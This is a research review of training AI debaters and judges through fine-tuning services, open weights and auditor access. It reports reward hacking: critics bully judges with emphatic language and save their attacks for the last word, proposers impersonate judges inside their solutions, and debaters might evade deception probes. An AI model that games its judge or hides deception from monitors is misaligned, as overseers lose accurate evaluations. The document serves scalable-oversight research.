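OpenAI's rules leave few ways around this. Customers can write a grader in Python, but the code has no network access, so it can't call a critic. They can combine several graders in a "multigrader", but only through arithmetic on their scores, so one grader can't pass a critique to another. A multigrader could still average several votes by the same judge.

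The service can therefore train whichever debater speaks last. It can also train debaters who each give a single speech simultaneously, because the researcher can store the opponent's speech in the file and show it only to the judge. It can't train an opening speech for its effect on later turns, which Arnesen and colleagues did by continuing each debate to the end.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has a more flexible option. Its guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, lists an endpoint grader, which sends each response to a server of the customer's choice and receives a score. That server could get a reply from a critic, run the rest of the debate, and then get a score from a judge. A researcher could then train a proposer against a live opponent. However, the June 2026 copy of the guide describes the endpoint grader as a private preview with an unpublished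 interface.

The choice of judge is also narrow. OpenAI's model grader must be one of nine OpenAI models, all from 2024 or 2025 and none fine-tuned, so a customer who has trained a well-calibrated judge can't use it as the grader. Microsoft's guide lists two models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Microsoft (2026) added three from the GPT-4.1 family. In OpenAI's version, the judge writes the score as a number, so the score has the weaknesses of stated confidence.

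Training a judge avoids most of these difficulties, because the debates are already finished and the researcher knows the right answers. The judge states a probability p, and a short Python grader computes

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards honest probabilities. If solutions of some kind are correct 70 percent of the time, a judge that states 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 1.0 earns only 0.70.

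### Alternating jobs as a substitute for self-play

In self-play each debater always faces the other's latest version, but a grader-based job trains one model on a fixed file of prompts. A customer can at best approximate self-play by training one side, using it to write new speeches, putting those speeches in a new file, and training the other side on that file. The ordinary service is enough for this if the two debaters speak once and simultaneously, but a proposer and a critic need something like the endpoint grader.

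Training the proposer and critic in alternating jobs can produce a cycle in which neither improves. For example, a proposer might be able to hide an error in either the algebra or the arithmetic, while the critic can check only one. If the critic checks the algebra, the next job trains the proposer to put its errors in the arithmetic. The following job trains the critic to check the arithmetic, and the one after that moves the errors back to the algebra. Each job ends with a high win rate against a stored opponent, although neither side has improved. The stable solution is for both sides to choose evenly at random between algebra and arithmetic, but training against an opponent that always makes the same choice doesn't reward this.

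Self-play can also cycle, but its small steps give a debater less time to specialise against an outdated opponent. A customer can get some of the same protection by filling each new file with speeches from all earlier versions of the opponent. In simple zero-sum games with a fixed list of moves, if players always respond to the opponent's average past play, their own average play approaches the equilibrium. That guarantee is worth little in debate, which has far too many possible speeches, but mixing in old opponents costs little. Arnesen and colleagues did something similar when they kept the pairs from their first round of training in the data for the second.

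Shorter jobs would come closer to self-play, but with one update per job, 100 updates for each side would take 200 jobs. OpenAI screens each new training file before the job starts, tests the finished model in 13 safety categories, and blocks models that fail too often. Customers can pause a job to test the model, but when they resume it, the opponent stays the same.

The services also select models in a way that works against debate research. OpenAI saves a version of the model at each validation step and keeps the three with the highest average reward. If a debater has learned to fool the judge, the version with the highest reward may be the one that fools it most, and the service may have discarded an earlier version that gave better answers. A researcher studying judge hacking would want versions from the whole run, but would have to pause the job regularly to get them.

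OpenAI warns customers about "grader hacking" and recommends comparing the grader's scores with human experts' scores. This check works for a company tuning a model on questions its staff can answer. A debate experiment needs problems with known answers to run the same check, and must withhold those answers from the judge.

### Self-play on Tinker

Tinker avoids the problem of stored opponents because the customer's program controls every step. The program samples a solution and then a critique of it from the same model, and sends the debate to any judge it can reach. It then calculates the rewards and uses Tinker to compute the gradients and update the weights. The next debate uses the updated model on both sides.

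Tinker doesn't change all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the trained model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 128, meaning that B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, the addition contains about 1 million, or 6 percent as many. Arnesen and colleagues used this rank for their debaters. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning, though it has an interest in saying so.

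In 2026, two researchers in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, used Tinker to train both sides of a proposer-critic debate. One open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played both roles. The debates covered the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model, without the debate training, in a second.

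They tried a short debate with one solution and one critique, and a longer one in which the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last. For comparison, they trained one proposer in consultancy, where the judge saw only the solution, and another directly on the correct answers. They expected training on correct answers to do best, debate second and consultancy worst.

Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The program compared each solution's reward with the average for the eight solutions to the same question, and each critique's reward with the average for the eight critiques. Separate averages matter because the critic may win most debates, and a shared average would then make nearly every critique look good and nearly every solution look bad.

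Each training step of the longer debate used about 5 million input tokens, 2 million generated tokens and 4 million training tokens. At Tinker's prices at the time, a step cost about $2.50, so 100 steps cost about $250. Running four setups three times each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run, and, as expected, both forms of debate finished above consultancy and below training on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the four methods did about equally well. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

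Meanwhile, the critic learned to hack the judge. In the longer debate, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic attacked every solution in harsh, emphatic language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or inadequate without pointing to a real error. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and then denounce the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge fell for the same tactics, but more slowly.

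The proposer was able to keep improving while its judge got worse because it learns from differences in reward within a group of solutions. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones. Among eight solutions, half of them correct, the average reward is 0.60, and correct solutions average 0.20 above that. If harsh critiques cut the acceptance rates to 20 and 5 percent, the average reward drops to 0.125, but correct solutions still average 0.075 above it. The training signal is weaker but still pushes the proposer toward correct solutions. If the judge came to reject everything, there would be no signal.

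The critic's dishonesty can matter even though a later user sees only the proposer's answer. The researchers knew about the damage because they had the correct answers. Without them, nobody could distinguish a judge that rejects 80 percent of correct solutions but still ranks solutions properly from one whose ranking has also failed. Kenton and colleagues saw the ranking fail too when they trained a critic without a length limit, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

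The rules of this debate encourage such behaviour because the critic always gains when the judge rejects the solution, gains nothing from honesty, and has the last word. The researchers suggest heavily penalising critics whose objections the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides give their final speeches simultaneously. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or lead to subtler tricks.

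The evidence for debate's gain over consultancy is weak, because it comes from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They also ran no comparison with an untrained critic, so the runs can't show that training the critic helped. The evidence for judge hacking is stronger, since the hacking appeared with both judges and the researchers could see it in the transcripts.

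The contrast with Arnesen and colleagues shows how much the debate format matters. Training made the judge more accurate in their debates, but here it made the judge less accurate and the answers better. Their debaters had equal roles and gave their final speeches simultaneously, so neither spoke last.

### Which closed models customers can still train

As part of its wind-down of fine-tuning, OpenAI has closed the service to new customers and, since July 2, 2026, has also refused jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. In October it retired o4-mini, the only model that its reinforcement fine-tuning could train, so the grader-based debate training described above is no longer possible there.

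According to a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the models still open to fine-tuning after October were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI will shut down all four on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who starts a job on the last permitted day, January 6, will have at most eight days to use the result.

Microsoft has kept fine-tuning available for the same models for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gives current customers more time, and Microsoft's retirement schedule from June 2026 extends this to the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini. Under that schedule, customers can also use the trained models until October 2027.

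| Provider | Closed models | What the customer can supply | Who can start a job | Jobs end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Example answers or pairs | Active existing customers | January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Example answers, and pairs for the GPT-4.1 family | Existing customers | April 2027 at the earliest |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | A grader | Existing customers | April 2027 at the earliest |
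| Microsoft | GPT-5 | A grader | Customers Microsoft invites | February 2027 at the earliest |

Under the schedule, training ended for everyone else when the base models retired in October 2026. When Microsoft is phasing out a model, it counts a subscription as an existing customer only if that subscription has already deployed the same version of the model. A new subscription in the same organisation doesn't qualify. An outside researcher starting in December 2026 is therefore probably too late to fine-tune any model in the table except GPT-5, which requires an invitation.

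Google has also let cloud customers fine-tune its closed Gemini models, and Amazon has done the same with its Nova models. A researcher without an old Microsoft subscription should check which models each company currently lists for fine-tuning, whether the service accepts a grader, and whether that grader can call an outside model.

A researcher with an old Microsoft subscription can still run a version of the Arnesen experiment on a closed model. *June Fine-Tuning Updates* (AliciaFrame, 2025) announced preference training for the whole GPT-4.1 family. The researcher could generate pairs of speeches with GPT-4.1, score them with a judge, train the model on the pairs, and repeat. This would test debate training on a much stronger debater than Llama-3-8B. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the result might not hold for the models people now need to supervise.

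None of these offers from OpenAI and Microsoft includes a GPT-6 model. Outsiders can still use the newest closed models as judges while they train an open-weight debater on Tinker. A run like the MATS project's would need 51,200 verdicts over 100 steps. The verdicts would cost about $2,500 with Claude Fable 5.2 as the judge, or ten times as much as the training, assuming 3,500 tokens of input and 500 of output per verdict. Researchers would also have to check whether the terms of the judge's provider allow them to use its model's outputs for training.

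Such a run would test whether a strong closed judge can withstand a debater trained against it. Only the makers of GPT-6 and Claude can currently test how those models would argue after the same training.

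## Full weights: what they add to debate training

A researcher who holds a model's weights can run and change the model without anyone's permission, and no provider can retire it. The researcher can update every parameter with any training algorithm, save versions of a debater and play them against one another, and read the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

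Tinker's customers can already do most of this with open-weight models, but they can't train all of the weights. Only the developer can do any of these things with a closed model, so the best evidence about debate training on closed models comes from their developers.

### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published results from training a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model played both proposer and critic on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. They trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67 percent of the test problems itself. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

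The proposer's reward was again the average of eight votes by the judge. Each training batch was roughly half solutions and half critiques.

To train a particular turn, the program generated the earlier turns once, sampled several versions of that turn, and continued the debate to the end from each version. With eight versions, this produces eight complete debates per problem. A full tree with eight options at each of three turns would produce 512.

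Two kinds of training without a critic served as comparisons. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on how well any judge could do.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
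| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The study's headline figure is the share of the gap between judge and correct answers that debate closed. With one more decimal place, it is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

or 45 percent. This figure is less certain than it looks, because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95 percent interval, 73.7 percent, the share would be 23 percent. If training on correct answers had peaked at the lower end of its own interval, 75.9 percent, the share would be 66 percent. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was the higher of the two judge-based peaks, but they warn that this is overconfident, since it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

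Accuracy after the peak probably matters more than a difference of two percentage points. It declined with further training when there was no critic, but levelled off when there was one. Anyone who needs a judge has no answer key, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

### Why the judge stayed reliable

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

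MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FP count the correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the wrong and correct ones that it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If the proposer then learns to persuade the judge regardless of correctness, and the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93 while the MCC falls to 0.33. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can be used to detect hacking by either side.

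Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Its evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. By 30 percent of the way through training, the proposer was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90 percent of solutions.

In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters during the day, in order, each placed on top of a pile, and always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer answered 2⁷ = 128, one for each set of earlier letters that might remain. Its solution included an imaginary critic who "can't find flaws" and an imaginary judge who approved the result, and the real judge accepted it. But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or may arrive at any point afterwards. If k earlier letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over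 all the sets gives 704.

With a critic, the impersonation didn't develop and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Some of the critiques were very good. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression and used a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. The critic correctly explained in fewer than 100 words that at the proposer's chosen value a cubic equation has one real root, but the problem requires three positive ones. The proposer's answer was about 15.86, and the true minimum is about 15.97.

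This worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long-winded arguments. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the critic has a built-in advantage because the proposer has to write first and the critic can adapt its attack to the solution. They therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

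Kenton and colleagues treat the cap as a stopgap. A subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may also block the critiques that matter most in debate. Even within the cap, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems and, at 150 words, turned to bold text and emphatic language. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

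They can tolerate some of this because they keep only the proposer's opening solution after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. This works as long as bad solutions remain easier to attack than good ones. In a further experiment, they trained critics on the correct answers. A critic learned fairly well to classify solutions as right or wrong, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the right verdict. This suggests that the judge limits how well the training works, perhaps because it was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

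A weaker judge benefited more from extra turns. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. Its accuracy held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply. With a reply, its final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with only a critique. The exchanges were poor, however, with the critic inventing quotations and the proposer answering with capital letters and accusations.

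### What the study needed from the weights

Surprisingly little of this required possession of the weights.

| Part of the study | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Eight votes from a frozen judge | Repeated sampling of the judge |
| One model that plays both roles and learns from both | A service such as Tinker |
| Penalty for long critiques | A service such as Tinker |
| Matches between saved versions of the debaters | A service that lets customers keep versions |
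| Training of every parameter | Full weights |
| The Gemini model, the training algorithm and the problem set | Google DeepMind's own systems |

The study also needed a lot of compute. The main comparison alone took eight training runs. Debate took more training steps than the baseline to reach its peak, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

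Kenton and colleagues trained every parameter, and it is an open question whether this mattered. They mention it when they contrast their results with those of the MATS project on Tinker, where the critic's tricks made the judge steadily worse. But they also used harder problems and stronger models, and, unlike the MATS researchers, they didn't cut the debaters' reasoning short. Nobody has yet compared training methods with everything else held the same.

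One reason to expect only a small difference between LoRA and full-weight training is that each debate gives the training algorithm little information. Eight votes allow nine possible scores, so one debate provides at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. A run of 51,200 debates, the size of the MATS project's, provides at most about 160,000 bits. The LoRA addition to a single large matrix can have about a million adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to store that much information. Even so, training all the weights might produce a large change in mathematical skill faster.

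An academic group could settle this by running the same debates twice on the same open-weight model, once with full training and once with LoRA. A common setup for full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to 480 gigabytes for a model with 30 billion parameters. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes, although processing the text takes up some of the remaining 160.

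### Before and after training

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate's main benefit appears during training. This may help explain why experiments without training, such as those by Elasky and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, have had mixed results.

Before training, no debater has learned to exploit the judge, so a critic can help only by pointing out something the judge would have missed, and a good judge misses little. During training, a critic can also keep tricks from earning reward, so that debaters don't come to rely on them. Experiments on models that have not been trained to debate can't measure this second benefit.

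Training can also produce a useful critic. The critic that DeepMind trained on correct answers learned to tell right from wrong solutions reasonably well, so a pairing that fails Elasky and colleagues' test of critic against judge today might pass it after training. This evidence covers only one family of models on one kind of problem, mathematics, which is probably the easiest setting for a critic because a wrong step is definitely wrong.

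Training also overrode instructions. In some runs, the prompt told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it complied, and sometimes it even wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training it was solving the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, apparently because a correct solution was the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a learned tendency.

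### Anthropic's experiment in 2023

Three years earlier, Anthropic had fine-tuned its own model, Claude 2, to debate. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes self-play between fine-tuned versions of the model on questions about passages that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing its opponent's. Earlier attempts at longer debates had failed because the models didn't respond to each other's arguments.

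The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. A debater defending answer A received

logit(A) − logit(B) = log P(A) − log P(B)

and its opponent received the same number with the sign reversed. The two sides of the equation are equal because the step from logits to probabilities subtracts the same constant from both, so log-probabilities would have been enough. This reward keeps growing as the judge becomes more certain. Moving the judge from 99 to 99.9 percent raises it from 4.6 to 6.9, whereas a share of eight votes would hardly change.

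Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. Over 50 steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge given the same training but no arguments stayed at about 67 percent, so the improvement came from reading arguments better rather than learning the questions. The debaters also won more often as training went on, and selecting the best of several arguments raised their win rate further.

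In these results, judges' accuracy hardly changed with the debaters' strength when the debaters were evenly matched, and it was much lower when the debater with the wrong answer was the stronger one. Radhakrishnan thought the flat trend might reflect the limits of models at the time. Arnesen and colleagues later found a small gain from training on the same kind of question.

### Equilibria that training may not reach

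The theoretical case for debate concerns debaters at equilibrium, and gradient training may never get there. A small example shows how. One player picks a number x and tries to raise the product xy, while the other picks y and tries to lower it. Neither can gain by moving alone when both numbers are zero. If each follows its gradient with step size η, the updates are

x ← x + ηy,  y ← y − ηx

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players spiral away from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by 64 percent in 100 steps. With η = 0.025, it grows by only 13 percent in 400 steps. Debate is far more complicated, but the example shows why a lower learning rate can help when two players learn at once.

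In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) claim to have found this kind of mismatch in practice. They tested prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a claim into many parts so that the opponent can't find the false one.

In prover–estimator debate, a prover splits a claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks the part whose probability it judges least accurate, and the process repeats on that part until it reaches something simple enough to check. The estimator doesn't have to find the false part. If it can determine that one part in ten is false, but neither model can identify which, the estimator can give each part a probability of 0.9, and the prover can't exploit those estimates.

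Guan and Hou trained separate copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters as prover and estimator, on questions about long stories. Larger closed models checked the final parts. The estimator's Brier score never improved steadily, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was near or below zero throughout. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium don't necessarily produce a signal that a model can learn from.

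The general point is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, which means that the prover barely changed. Guan and Hou updated it only every fifth iteration, so a run of 100 iterations contained just 20 updates. With so little change, the experiment can't show how the prover's incentives would have shaped its behavior. They describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but scale is the first limitation they list. The small models also had trouble splitting a claim into relevant parts. The paper does show that the weights are of little use without computing power, since the 8-billion-parameter run needed 200 gigabytes of GPU memory and took four days to complete 120 iterations.

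Google DeepMind's debaters did learn in a simpler game. To check, Kenton and colleagues saved versions of the model during training and matched each proposer against slightly earlier and later critics. They needed this comparison because a steady win rate in self-play could mean either that both sides had stopped improving or that both were improving equally fast. Later critics beat a fixed proposer more often until about 25 percent of the way through training, and later proposers did better against a fixed critic until about 40 percent. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling. This suggests that play stabilized, but not that it reached the equilibrium the theory describes, because both players may simply have stopped finding better arguments.

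*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, part of a research agenda at the UK AI Security Institute, lists guarantees about exploration among the things debate still needs. The safety case also relies on online training, in which the developer keeps training the model while people use it. Only the developer can do that for a closed model.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on GPT-6 or Claude, but they can train an open-weight model, and the best of these aren't far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one.

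The lag is longer by other measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities. Raschka points out that developers may also have stronger models they haven't released.

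A lag of this size is a minor problem for debate research. DeepMind used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, and a model months behind the best closed models of late 2026 is far more capable. An outsider could therefore test debate training on a stronger debater than DeepMind's.

Money is the bigger obstacle. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training would take 48 terabytes of memory, or 600 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. With LoRA, the frozen weights would fit on about 38 such GPUs at one byte per parameter. Most outside groups will train a much smaller model, so their lag behind the frontier will be longer than the headline figures.

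Conclusions about the rules of debate are the most likely to carry over from a stand-in model. If critics on several open models from different developers learn to bully the judge whenever they speak last, then letting the critic speak last is probably a bad idea for Claude too. The same reasoning applies to word limits and to training the critic along with the proposer. Testing one model isn't enough, though, because DeepMind and the MATS project ran similar games, and the judge held steady in one and deteriorated in the other.

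Experiments on open-weight models don't establish how a particular closed model would behave. Whether GPT-6 would hold back when criticising a copy of itself, or how readily Claude would learn to deceive a judge, depends on how each company trained its model, and researchers can infer little about that from similar benchmark scores. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test. A debater that refuses so little may learn to deceive faster than a closed model would, or at least need less training to argue for a false answer.

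### Judges that read activations

A judge that reads only text has no direct way to tell an honest mistake from a lie. With the weights, a researcher could also show the judge something of what the debater computed while it wrote. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form it computes

s = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b come from labelled examples. The score s might be the probability that the model believes what it is writing to be false. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes probes that predict truthfulness with high accuracy, but adds that this kind of detection is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

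Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, suggested giving debaters tools to inspect each other's internals and show the judge what they find. In the forum discussion *Scalable oversight*, one participant objects that access to weights and activations lets a debater expose deception but doesn't give it a motive to do so. The debate game supplies that motive only if both models are really trying to win, and two copies of a deceptive model might not be.

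Labelled examples of lying are hard to find. When experimenters assign the answers, they know which debater is defending a false one, but a probe trained on those debates might detect the instruction to defend it and miss a debater that lies without being told to. In proposer-critic debate, experimenters know which solutions are wrong, but most of the wrong solutions are probably honest mistakes.

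Deception may not have a single internal signal to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares it to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program doesn't need an internal feature that represents the tactic, because ordinary search can produce each such move. The paper describes this exact mechanism as not very likely in language models, but uses it to show that strategic-looking behaviour needn't have a common cause that a probe could detect.

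Putting the probe into the reward would create another problem. Suppose the proposer receives r − λs, where s is the probe's deception score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can lower s by making the proposer more honest, or by shifting its activations until the probe no longer detects its lies, which is judge hacking with the probe as the target. Using the probe only to audit debates would be safer, although training might still shift a debater's activations by accident in ways that stop the probe from working.

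No published debate experiment appears to have tried either approach. DeepMind and Anthropic could both have read their debaters' activations, but they gave their judges only text. *Latent Debate* (2025) may be the nearest work, though it has no opposing debaters or separate judge. It treats signals from different layers and words inside a single model as arguments for "true" or "false" and trains a small classifier on their structure to detect hallucinations.

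Outsiders could run the missing experiment on an open-weight debater, with or without training it. They couldn't apply the probe to a closed model, because w fits the activations of the model it came from. Even if the method worked on Kimi, Anthropic would have to build and test a new probe for Claude.

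## What outside auditors can run against closed models

### Three audit questions

An auditor who asks whether debate works on a closed model such as Claude may mean any of three questions, and answering each requires different access to the model.

Outside auditors can most easily test whether debate helps a particular judge check the model's answers. They need text from the model, a judge, and questions with known answers. Public prompt-only access is enough, although visible reasoning would make failures easier to explain.

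Auditors have a harder time testing whether debate still helps when the debaters are optimised to win. They can test this partly with best-of-N sampling, which strengthens a debater without training it, but a full test requires training the model on a judge's verdicts.

If a developer says it trained a model by debate, an auditor may also want to know whether the training made the model honest. To find out, the auditor needs a comparison model trained without debate and records showing whether the judge's verdicts stayed accurate during training. Testing the model's answers isn't enough, because a model that tells the truth on 95 percent of the test questions might have done so without debate training, and a model that lies only where nobody can check could get the same score.

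### The argument over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send prompts and read replies, which was nearly all that companies were publicly known to allow then. Queries can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out, and the results depend on which prompts the auditor thinks of. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting misses. In a debate audit, fine-tuning would help show whether a model that lies badly is unable to lie better or is holding back.

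An auditor could also use a model's activations to check whether it panders to users' politics. The auditor would train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a debater's activations contain information about which judge it is facing.

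Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data, code and the results of internal tests. This access matters more than the weights for the question about honesty, because the weights don't record how often the judge was wrong during training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, though it considers such access the minimum for an informative audit. In its view, black-box access tests the system as it actually behaves, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Neither paper treats black-box access as enough for every purpose, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. To find out whether debate helps a judge today, an auditor mostly needs to see how the model ordinarily behaves, which prompting shows.

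Companies' main objection to deeper access is security. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that has no safeguards. Even log-probabilities can let an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). This gives companies another reason to withhold log-probabilities from the public.

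Casper and colleagues reply that companies can let auditors run tests on a model without letting them copy it. Auditors can run their analysis on the developer's servers through an interface, or work in a secure room on site. Contracts can set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues admit that a safe interface is hard to design, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix of access types and their risks, which RUSI describes as still evolving.

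The other objection is that supervising evaluators takes up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies adopt standard terms, instead of negotiating each evaluation afresh, and appoint one person to coordinate it. These steps would help with short evaluations, but they wouldn't reduce the time that debate training would also need on the developer's computers.

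### Access levels and the parts of debate

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. They designed these levels for testing dangerous capabilities, but they also fit debate quite well.

| Level | What it adds for the auditor | What this allows in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Text from the released model | Debates between prompted models, and best-of-N |
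| AL1 | Visible reasoning, versions without refusal training, saved versions from training, and at least 20 business days | Debaters more willing to argue for false answers, and matches between earlier and later versions |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the auditor's data | One-word scoring with a closed judge, and training on winning speeches |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, and fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss function | Training on wins and losses, and probes for deception |

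A helpful-only model, which is a version without refusal training, follows instructions that the released model would decline. It is useful when an auditor assigns one debater a false answer to defend. But leaving out refusal training does not remove honesty training, so a helpful-only model may still lie badly. Its behaviour is also weaker evidence about the model that the public uses.

Saved versions may be the most useful part of AL1 for a model trained by debate. An auditor with only text access could repeat Google DeepMind's matches between earlier and later debaters if the developer supplied enough versions from the training run.

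The difference between AL2 and AL3 matters for learning from losing speeches. Fine-tuning on example speeches can't directly make a losing speech less likely, because that requires a different loss function that gives the speech a negative weight. An auditor with AL2 could still run several rounds of best-of-N and fine-tuning. That would put much more pressure on the judge than sampling alone, though it isn't the training that the 2018 proposal describes.

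*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits by how much confidence in a company as a whole they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, cover interviews, documents and computing hardware as well as models.

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. The auditor gets several versions of the model, its visible reasoning and its logits, and so could use one-word scoring, which Charnock and colleagues' scheme reserves for AL2. An AAL-2 audit takes months and adds interviews, samples of training logs, and the chance to reproduce some of the company's own tests. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could begin to check a claim about debate training. At AAL-3 the auditor has full access to the models and detailed records of training. AAL-4 is meant to detect even well-resourced deception by the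 company.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of that year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if companies and funders invested in the necessary tools.

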